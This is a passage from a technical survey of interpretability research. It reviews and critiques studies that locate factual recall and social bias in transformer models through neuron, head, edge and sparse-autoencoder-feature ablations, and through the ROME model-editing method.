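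For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons that had an attribution score of at least 20% of the maximum. It then kept only those that recurred across most phrasings of the same fact, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or particular words. This left an average of 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

Dai and colleagues used an attribution score to choose neurons for each fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When they chose neurons by activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%. The attribution score already selects neurons with large ablation effects, so some fall was expected and its size is more informative. The fall was moderate. An answer with a probability of 50% would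 drop to about 35% and could easily remain the model's first choice.

The neurons were fairly specific. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different ones. To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Targeting places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6% on those facts and by 1.1% on other relations. Targeting work locations raised it by 141.2%, but also raised it by 10.1% on other relations.

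A neuron can also affect the answer indirectly, by activating other neurons that promote it. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) call the neurons that contribute directly to the prediction "value neurons" and those that activate them "query neurons". A search limited to direct contributions misses the query neurons. Yu and Ananiadou looked for both types in both attention and MLP layers.

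### Knowledge circuits

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that all this work treats components in isolation. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters. They also applied the same procedure to facts and social biases, so the two can be compared directly.

The procedure starts from the full graph $G$ and goes through its edges in order. For each edge $e$, it zero-ablates the edge and computes how far the log probability of the expected answer $o$ falls:

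$$S(e) = \log p_G(o) - \log p_{G \setminus e}(o).$$

If the fall is below a threshold, the edge stays deleted and the search continues on the smaller graph. The circuit can therefore depend on the order in which edges are tested. If two edges carry the same information, the search can delete the first because the second still supplies that information, and then keep the second because nothing else does.

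Yao and colleagues then ran each circuit alone and counted how often the expected answer was among its ten most probable words. They call this measure completeness, but it corresponds to faithfulness as defined earlier. The results for GPT-2 Medium were as follows.

| Relation | Edges kept | Circuit, search prompts | Full model, new prompts | Circuit, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (fact) | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
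| Country of a landmark (fact) | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country (fact) | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person (fact) | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Religion from name (bias) | 423 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Age from occupation (bias) | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender from occupation (bias) | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Birthplace from name (bias) | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |

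The full model scored 1.00 on the search prompts for all eight relations, because Yao and colleagues had chosen items it could answer. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the new prompts. Across these eight relations and six others, the circuits kept less than 10% of the graph and averaged 0.73 on the search prompts.

Several circuits beat the full model on new prompts. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise, but the generous scoring could also explain the result. Many countries share a few official languages, so a circuit that promoted common language names for every country could often place the right one in its top ten without recalling anything about the country. Testing whether the circuit's ranking changes with the country would help decide between these explanations. The capital-city circuit cannot be judged on new prompts because the full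 model also failed on every one.

The scoring is even less suitable for biases, because it only measures whether the stereotyped answer is in the top ten. A circuit that ranks words for both genders in its top ten gets a full score even if it gives them equal probability. The gender score of 0.66 therefore does not measure how much of the bias the circuit preserves.

Yao and colleagues also describe the circuit that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete "The official language of France is". One head in layer 14 attends to the relation and promotes words such as "language". Another head in layer 14 attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". The MLP block in layer 17 combines the two heads' outputs, and "French" becomes the top-ranked word. In TinyLlama, the answer rises to the top rank within a few layers, whereas in the GPT-2 models it rises gradually. Ablating a few layers may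 therefore have a larger effect in TinyLlama, but the ranks alone do not establish this.

In a separate experiment, they ablated heads that join a circuit only when the prompt includes worked examples.

| Task | Intact model | These heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation of a person (fact) | 35.17 | 23.27 | 31.60 |
| Gender from occupation (bias) | 86.97 | 59.54 | 86.54 |

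Removing these heads clearly affects both the fact and the bias more than removing random heads does. However, these heads mostly attend to the examples in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that both tasks use heads that attend to examples, but it doesn't show that the model stores facts and stereotypes in the same place.

### Recall in newer models

The evidence that MLP blocks do most of the recall comes largely from GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the finding may not hold for other model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than MLP blocks do. It argues that the freezing test used by Meng and colleagues does not suppress attention enough, so it blocks each module's output directly. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention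 played a stronger role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, than in GPT-2.

Guo and colleagues found that layer 9 attention in GPT-2 small is sensitive to a change of subject. This fits the view of Geva and colleagues that attention heads bring information about the subject to the last position.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, tested whether a model can lose recall but keep reasoning. They ranked layers, heads and neurons by how differently they behaved on recall and reasoning prompts, then disabled the ones linked more strongly to each task. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling a random set of components of equal size lowered both by 2%.

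This is the right kind of comparison because it measures a second ability and includes random components, but the experiment is too small and too loosely described to settle much. With only 30 recall prompts, each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points. If the reported falls are in percentage points, the recall effect is four or five answers and the control effect is less than one. The paper describes the intervention only as zeroing or replacing activations, and the choice between them can change the size and even the sign of an effect. The abstract claims consistent results for Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

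The recall and reasoning prompts also differ in whether they contain the answer. One recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?", while its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Components that respond more strongly to the recall prompt may therefore be involved in any task where the prompt lacks the answer. Fartale and colleagues also recorded activations only at the final token, so they could not directly examine the subject's position, where earlier studies found that much of the recall happens.

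The paper's layer labels are also hard to reconcile with its text, which assigns recall to early layers and reasoning to later ones. Cross-validation consistently classed only layers 1, 2 and 18 as reasoning layers. It classed 15 of the 28 layers as recall layers, including 19 and 25. The ablation gives some evidence that recall and reasoning depend on partly different components, but not that they occupy separate parts of the network.

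A component that contributes to factual answers at one stage of training may not do so at another. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, identified such components in OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, by tracing contributions back from the output, without ablation. They compared the final model with a snapshot taken after 838 billion of about 2.7 trillion training tokens. The two sets of attention heads that contributed only to particular answers had an overlap of 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. MLP blocks kept their roles more consistently. The model had reached 80% accuracy on facts about locations long before that snapshot, so the heads it used kept changing after it could already answer most of these questions.

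### Does a fact's location show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues followed causal tracing with an edit to the weights, called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. They tune a value $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, then change the matrix to

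$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the edited block produces the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$, estimated from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, limits the disturbance to other subjects. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the edit produced the new answer in 99.8% of cases. Meng and colleagues took results like this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

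If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered, edited the fact at different layers with ROME, and compared the results.

A larger tracing effect did not predict more successful editing. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

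They then tried four variants of the editing task, including one that erases a fact instead of replacing it. Editing success was most closely related to the causal tracing results in Fact Forcing, where the edit must make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing. Even there, editing a fixed early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

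One possible reply is that ROME works too well for this test to show much about where facts are stored. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, but ROME succeeded far outside those layers too. Its algebra works for any matrix, whether or not that matrix held the original fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, applies ROME to three matrices in Mamba-2.8b, which is not a transformer. A successful edit therefore cannot confirm that a fact was stored at the edited location.

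Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the original storage of a fact in place and add a stronger signal to the circuit, which could explain how an edit can succeed elsewhere. In one case, they edited GPT-2 to answer "Intel". A head that had previously copied the word "controller" from the subject's position now extracted "Intel" from it. But the edited model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. In another case, they changed a person's home country from France to China, and the model then answered "China" when asked about the currency of that person's home country.

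If this is right, the objection applies more strongly to editing than to ablation. An edit can override a fact from many places, whereas an ablation tests whether the model needs a particular component. The results from Hase and colleagues remove one of the main arguments for the claim that certain MLP blocks are necessary for recall, but they do not refute the claim itself.

### Knowledge or patterns of expression?

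Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, question whether the located components contain facts. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron common to every pair with "these" or "those". Setting it to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely.

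It also made "scattered" less likely. This word does not require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is correct), but it occurs mostly with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Since neurons for facts appear in the same layers and are about as localised, they argue that these also hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

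They also point out that the effects are weak. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of test sentences. For facts, they cite results in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changes answers much more reliably, but the changes do not carry over to related sentences. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome. The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

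Dai and colleagues examined the neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Their average activation was 6.36 on a sentence that stated this fact but only 1.27 on one that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences contain "Dublin" and "Ireland", so the presence of both names cannot explain the difference. The neurons might still respond to the phrase "capital and largest city", which appears in both of the sentences that activated them most. A sentence that stated the fact in unusual words would better test whether they respond to the fact itself.

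The small number of reversed choices is also weaker evidence than it seems. Counting reversals, like measuring accuracy, misses effects too small to change the model's choice, and other components may compensate for the ones removed.

The failed reversals are harder to dismiss, but the edits may still have located something. A model trained to predict the next word may use different weights to go from "Canada" to "Ottawa" than from "Ottawa" to "Canada". If so, editing one association would leave the other intact. Niu and colleagues would not call either association knowledge, since someone who knows the fact can use it in both directions. If ablating a component lowers the probability of "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is", this shows only that the model needs the component for that kind of prompt. To claim that the component carries the fact, an experimenter would also have to test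 reversed sentences and synonyms.

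## Removing heads, neurons and edges that carry social bias

Researchers have looked for social bias with much the same tools they use to locate facts. Early studies mostly swapped activations between prompts to find components that push the model towards a stereotyped word. Later studies tried to remove such components, with effects ranging from a moderate reduction in measured bias to almost none.

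### Putting "man" in place of "nurse" inside the model

Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 make it continue "The nurse said that" differently from "The man said that". They ran the model on the "nurse" prompt but gave one component, $z$, the activation it has on the "man" prompt. They called the result the component's indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect of } z = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{y(u;\ z \leftarrow z_{\text{man}})}{y(u)} - 1\right].$$

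Here $u$ is a prompt and $y$ is the ratio of anti-stereotypical to stereotypical probability introduced earlier. An indirect effect of 1 means the swap doubles this ratio. For professions stereotyped as male, such as "doctor", the replacement comes from "woman". The swap is a counterfactual replacement rather than a removal. Like the total effect, the indirect effect mixes the stereotype with the meaning of "man".

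For neurons, they used 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 numbers in the model's state at the profession word, either in the embedding or after a given layer. Swapping all of them in GPT-2 small had an average effect of 112.3. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match this, and 57% of those came from the embedding and the first layer. This is unsurprising, because replacing much of the embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is close to changing the word in the prompt.

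The effects of swapping each neuron alone added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act in synergy, but part of the gap arises because the effect is measured as a change in a ratio. Independent contributions that add in the logit difference multiply in the ratio, so many small contributions totalling 4.0 would together raise the ratio by a factor of $e^4$. That is an effect of about 54, roughly half of the joint effect of 112.3. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the single effects sum to 2.9 and the joint effect is 225.2, so the same calculation accounts for less than a tenth of the joint effect.

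For attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. They changed "she" to "he", recorded each head's attention from the pronoun, and copied those weights into the run with "she". Swapping the weights of ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as swapping them all, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. A well-chosen subset can match the total partly because many of the remaining heads reduce the effect. Unlike neurons, heads seemed to act mostly independently, since the sum of their individual effects was within about 11% of the joint effect.

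However, the effect that these ten heads reproduce is small. Changing the pronoun altered the ratio by an average of 11.5% across all 160 examples, and by 25% only after Vig and colleagues excluded examples with negative or weak effects.

### Three searches for the same heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the heads that bring gender information to the last position of the prompt, where GPT-2 small predicts the pronoun. They used 5,083 prompts of the "The nurse said that" type, again with "man" and "woman" as replacements, and compared three search methods:

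- Causal mediation analysis, the method of Vig and colleagues, swaps the output of one head at a time. Chintam and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest effects.
- Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) tests and deletes edges one by one, like the search by Yao and colleagues, but swaps activations instead of zeroing them.
- DiffMask+, their own method, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each head, which controls how much of the head's output comes from the replacement prompt. Training favours a large change in the pronoun, few selected heads and little change to the rest of the output distribution.

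The same five heads ranked in the top ten under all three methods. Three random sets of ten heads would share about 0.05 heads on average, so chance cannot explain the agreement. But the methods used the same prompts and replacements, so any bias in these would affect all three.

The selected heads were mostly in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the prompts, because the earlier head experiments tested which person a pronoun refers to. The two groups also intervened differently. Vig and colleagues swapped attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues swapped what each head adds at the last position. A claim that gender bias sits in certain layers of GPT-2 small therefore needs to include both the kind of prompt and the kind of intervention.

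To reduce bias, Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned these heads rather than ablating them. They used text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns and left the rest of the model unchanged. On CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of more and less stereotypical sentence pairs, tuning the ten DiffMask+ heads lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 0.58 to 0.55. Tuning ten random heads did not lower it. On a second benchmark, WinoBias, tuning the DiffMask+ heads improved the score by 0.9% and tuning the random heads improved it by 1.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. Tuning either set raised perplexity by about 17%.

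The search therefore found better heads to tune for CrowS-Pairs but not for the other benchmark. Even the CrowS-Pairs result is indirect evidence about where the bias comes from, because training can make a head counteract a bias that arises elsewhere, much as ROME can insert a fact at a layer that never stored it.

### Estimating the effect of every edge

Testing each head of GPT-2 small takes 144 interventions per prompt, but testing each edge takes 32,491. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace these interventions with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $e$ be an edge's activation on the original prompt, $e'$ its activation on a corrupted prompt, and $L$ the behaviour of interest, such as the logit difference between "she" and "he". The estimate treats $L$ as if it changed along a straight line:

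$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial e$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with each number in the activation. One run on each prompt in a pair provides the activations for all edges, and one backward pass, the computation normally used in training, provides all the gradients. EAP therefore needs three passes per pair, however many edges the model has. It averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top ones as the circuit.

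EAP's estimates for individual edges can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real interventions in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. EAP still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, so a ranking can pick out the important edges even when the estimated sizes are wrong.

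EAP is especially unreliable where the behaviour has levelled off. Suppose an edge carries a single number $e$, which corruption reduces from 3 to 0, and that $L = \tanh(e)$, which flattens out near 1. The true change in $L$ is −0.995. But the slope at $e = 3$ is only about 0.01, so EAP estimates a change of −0.03 and would probably discard the edge.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. Their variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

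$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial z_v},$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the receiver's input, and $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. They use $m = 5$. If the activation in the example above changes in step with the embeddings, five steps give an estimate of −0.70. Dai and colleagues used a similar average to find knowledge neurons, but they scaled the neuron itself. EAP-IG blends the whole input, so its score need not equal the effect of ablating the edge even with many steps.

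Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits found by both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including gender bias. For gender bias, they used 986 prompts like "The nurse said that", with equal numbers of male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions. To measure faithfulness, they corrupted every edge outside the circuit and rescaled the logit difference so that the full model scores 1 and the fully corrupted model scores 0.

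On this task, both EAP and EAP-IG found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8. The search normally stopped at 1,000 edges, which is 3% of the model, and never went beyond 2,000. Scores from real interventions gave better circuits up to 500 edges. Integrated gradients brought no clear benefit on this task, but they helped more on a factual task, in which the model had to name a country after a prompt such as "Tirana, the capital of". There, EAP-IG circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP circuits at every size tested.

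A few per cent of the edges can therefore reproduce most of the pronoun preference, which is good evidence that the preference is localised. But the circuit may also include edges that process the literal meaning of "man" and "woman", because the corrupted prompts again contain those words.

### Nationality and profession prompts

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used EAP to find edges and then tried to reduce bias by corrupting them. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, which has about 6.5 billion parameters by their count. They used four templates:

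- "Afghan people are so"
- "As expected, Afghan people are so"
- "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded"
- "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised"

They filled the nationality templates with 224 nationalities and the gender templates with 320 professions. For the corrupted prompts, they tried both a nonsense word ("abc" or "xyz") and a word for which the models had shown little bias ("Emirati" or "broadcaster").

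To measure bias, Chandna and colleagues took the ten most probable next tokens. For nationality, they added each token to the prompt and had a sentiment classifier label the result as positive or negative. For gender, they used word lists to label each token as male, female or neutral. If $P^+_j$ is the probability of the $j$-th positive or male token and $P^-_j$ that of the $j$-th negative or female token, their two measures for a prompt are

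$$L_1 = \sum_j P^+_j - \sum_j P^-_j, \qquad L_2 = \sum_j P^+_j.$$

They then averaged over prompts. For the rest of the study, they chose $L_2$ and the replacements "Emirati" and "broadcaster", because $L_2$ mostly changed less when they kept only the important edges. In GPT-2 small, it changed by about 0.04 on both the positive nationality prompts and the male-biased gender prompts. In Llama-2, it changed by 0.21 and 1.06 respectively. A sum of probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the 1.06 cannot be a plain difference in $L_2$, and the units are unclear.

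$L_2$ is also a questionable measure of bias. A model that described every nationality in the same positive terms would have a high $L_2$ without favouring any of them. Conversely, an ablation can lower $L_2$ by making the continuations negative, or by spreading probability over words outside the top ten.

The classification of nationalities also depends on wording. In GPT-2 small, adding "As expected," raised the number of nationalities with mostly positive continuations from 92 to 141. In GPT-2 Large, the same phrase lowered it from 139 to 69. In Llama-2, the number was 216 with or without the phrase.

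### Is the bias "highly localized"?

Chandna and colleagues describe the computations behind bias as "highly localized". Their main evidence is a curve showing how $L_2$ falls as they ablate more of the top-scoring edges. In GPT-2 small and Llama-2, $L_2$ had fallen by more than 90% by the time they had ablated the top 40% of edges. In GPT-2 Large, the same drop required ablating the top 60%.

How well this supports the claim depends on what the percentages refer to, which is unclear from the paper. If they are shares of all edges, 40% means about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 637,000 in Llama-2. If they are shares of the 400 top edges that Chandna and colleagues used to reduce bias in GPT-2 small, 40% means 160 edges, or 0.5% of the model's edges. But corrupting all 400 reduced bias by at most 36%, so a fall of over 90% from 160 of them would be hard to explain. An appendix also mentions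 ablating one to ten edges at a time, but such a large fall from so few edges would be hard to explain too.

The percentages are therefore probably shares of all edges. If so, the curve does not show that bias is localised, because deleting 40% of a model's edges could ruin its output regardless of which edges were deleted. Chandna and colleagues describe no comparison with randomly chosen edges.

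The size of the fall, over 90%, is also puzzling. As Hanna and colleagues note, replacing every edge's activation with its corrupted value is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, so the curve should end at the value of $L_2$ for "Emirati people are so". Chandna and colleagues chose "Emirati" because they saw no bias in its continuations, so a reasonable share of those continuations should be positive. Such a large fall suggests either that the activations were replaced with something else, such as zero, or that the partly corrupted models no longer produced sensible continuations.

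The paper's second argument is that the important edges cluster in a few layers. These are layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 small (five of 12) and layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 in Llama-2 (14 of 32). The paper says that its plot includes only layers with more than 20% of the important edges. If each edge counted once, at most four layers could each have more than 20%, so the threshold must mean something else.

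The individual edges with the highest scores do not look specialised for bias either. For "Afghan people are so", the top edge in GPT-2 small connects the last MLP block to the logits. For the gender templates, it connects the embeddings to the first MLP block. Hanna and colleagues found this second edge essential for subject-verb agreement, which is unrelated to gender.

The journal version of *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Bashir, Chandna and Sen, 2025) still describes bias as "highly localized" in its abstract, which is the same as the preprint's except that it omits a link to the code. The journal version also lists the authors in a different order.

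The circuits that Hanna and colleagues found are better evidence for localisation, at least for pronouns. They show how few edges are enough to reproduce a preference, but they don't show how many an experimenter must remove to eliminate it.

### Corrupting the top edges

To reduce bias without retraining, Chandna and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt and on its corrupted version. They then copied the corrupted activations into the original run, only along the edges with the highest EAP scores. They used the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small (1.2% of its edges), 1,000 in GPT-2 Large (0.12%) and 3,000 in Llama-2 (0.19%). The measured bias changed as follows.

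| Template | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.88% | +8.89% | −9.16% |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.37% | −71.30% | −35.40% |
| "The doctor … everyone scolded" | −21.85% | −2.87% | −28.84% |
| "The doctor … everyone praised" | −19.86% | −1.15% | −25.00% |

In GPT-2 small, bias fell on all four templates, and the falls are substantial given how small a share of the edges was corrupted. But in GPT-2 Large, the procedure raised nationality bias by 8.89% on one template and lowered it by 71.30% on another that differs only in the words "As expected,". Chandna and colleagues also found that the important edges for these two templates barely overlap, and that corrupting edges often lowered performance on unrelated language tasks.

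This measure can fall without the model becoming more balanced. For nationalities with mostly positive continuations on the first template, positive words made up 65.9% of the combined probability of positive and negative words in GPT-2 small. A relative fall of 24% would bring that share to an even 50%. If the reported percentages are on this scale, a fall of 35.88% would reduce the share to about 42%, making negative words more probable than positive ones.

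Copying activations from "Emirati people are so" also makes the model respond partly as if the prompt were about Emiratis. Its description of Afghans may become less negative only because the prompt's subject has been partly overwritten, while the model's associations with Afghans remain intact. A better test would check whether the model can still state facts about Afghanistan under the same intervention.

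### Zeroing units that respond to stereotypes

D'Souza set activations to zero instead of replacing them, and measured the results on StereoSet. In his first experiment, he looked for single units in GPT-2 small that respond more strongly to stereotypes than to other words. If $a_s$, $a_a$ and $a_u$ are a unit's activations for the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated word, its score is

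$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a} + \frac{a_s}{a_u}\right).$$

A unit scores 1 if it responds equally to all three. The highest score was 707,766, for one of the 768 numbers in the output of the MLP block in layer 7, on items about "gentlemen". A score this high could mean that the unit responds almost only to the stereotype, or that its activation was divided by a number close to zero. For example, an activation of 0.7 divided by one of 0.000001 gives 700,000.

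The ablations support this explanation. D'Souza zeroed the 100 highest-scoring units of each type one at a time and measured how much the log-likelihood of the stereotypical word fell.

| Unit | Average fall | Median fall | Largest fall | Removals with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.71% | 51% |
| Attention head output | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.25% | 42% |
| MLP output | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.38% | 41% |

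Of the 100 removals of each type, 41 to 51 had the opposite effect, which is close to the half expected by chance. Even a larger fall in the stereotypical word's probability would not have shown a reduction in bias, because the anti-stereotypical word might have become less likely by the same amount.

The thesis gives conflicting figures for the largest effect. The table's maximum is 0.71%, which agrees with its caption ("< 1%"). The text says that no ablation reduced the likelihood by more than 2.38%, while the conclusion gives a limit of 0.03%, which is the table's average for MLP outputs. All these figures are small, so the discrepancy does not change the overall result.

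In his second experiment, D'Souza removed a whole group of units from GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. He first trained a probe on the outputs of the attention heads to tell stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones. The probe was about 73% accurate for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama. He then used Shapley values to estimate how much each head contributed to this accuracy. Shapley values average a component's contribution over many random orders of adding the components. He then did the same for single units within the top 10% of heads.

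Removing about 5% of the probe's input units reduced its accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. Reaching that level by removing whole heads required removing about 20% of them. D'Souza then zeroed the roughly 400 units with high Shapley values in the running models and computed the models' StereoSet scores. The ideal stereotype score, *ss*, is 50.

| Model and items | *ss* before | *ss* after | *lms* before | *lms* after |
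|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fill-in items | 61.78 | 61.68 | 96.49 | 96.25 |
| GPT-2 small, follow-up sentences | 50.16 | 50.02 | 85.07 | 85.07 |
| GPT-2 small, average | 55.97 | 55.85 | 90.78 | 90.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, average | 58.22 | 57.68 | 91.14 | 90.97 |

In GPT-2 small, the average stereotype score fell by 0.12 points. The test set has 4,229 items, so the model switched away from the stereotyped option on a net total of about five. The language modelling score, *lms*, also fell by 0.12 points. In Llama, the stereotype score fell by 0.54 points, or about 23 items. D'Souza reports no StereoSet scores for removing random units, so even the change in Llama may have nothing to do with the choice of units. The combined iCAT score rose from 79.28 to 79.39 in GPT-2 small and from 75.33 to 76.14 in Llama, but changes this small are weak support for his conclusion that the experiment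 had localised a "bias circuit".

The probe and StereoSet also test different abilities. The probe classifies a sentence after the model has processed the stereotypical word, whereas the StereoSet score depends on the probability the model assigns to that word beforehand. Units that help the model recognise a stereotype in a finished sentence do not necessarily help it predict one.

D'Souza also trained a separate probe on GPT-2 small's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. It was 73.4% accurate, about as good as the probe on the attention heads, so the 400 units may have encoded little more than which words the sentence contained. D'Souza suggests that later studies use sparse autoencoders to isolate the stereotype, because a single neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts.

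## Removing sparse autoencoder features

Zeroing a single neuron can disturb several unrelated concepts, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained on the activations at one place in a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are active only on text about one recognisable subject, so removing one should in principle remove only one concept.

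### What removing a feature computes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation on this token. The vector $b$ is constant, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Everything except the error makes up the reconstruction, $\hat x$. A standard SAE computes its feature activations as

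$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c),$$

where $W$ and $c$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each of these activations has 512 numbers, and each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times as many.

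To zero-ablate feature $i$, an experimenter subtracts its contribution and leaves everything else in place:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, v_i.$$

Suppose the feature has an activation of 3, and one unit along $v_i$ adds 0.2 to the logit difference between "she" and "he". The ablation then lowers the difference by 0.6, not counting any resulting changes in later components. If the feature is inactive on that token, the ablation changes nothing.

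To isolate the effect of removing a feature, the experimenter has to keep the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$ in the sum. Setting the feature to zero and passing on only the decoded features gives $x - f_i(x)v_i - \varepsilon(x)$, so the measured effect reflects the removal of both the feature and the error. In Pythia-70M, the error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model on a grammar task.

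Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, measured the same damage for facts. They replaced the residual stream vector at a city's name with its SAE reconstruction, without ablating any features. When they did this after layer 1, the model kept 95% of its knowledge about the cities with an SAE from OpenAI, 56% with one by the researcher Joseph Bloom, and 1% with one from the research group Apollo. If an experimenter ablated features in the Apollo SAE without adding the error back, every feature would seem essential.

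Setting an SAE feature to zero is easier to justify than setting a neuron to zero. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) argues that zeroing features is equivalent to mean-ablating activations if the SAE is well trained. This is roughly right for a feature that is inactive on most text, since its average is close to zero. But a feature that is active at every profession in a set of prompts has an average well above zero at those positions, so zero and mean ablation can give different results, as they do for heads.

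### How experimenters choose features

With tens of thousands of features per layer, experimenters have to select a few before they ablate anything. They use three kinds of score.

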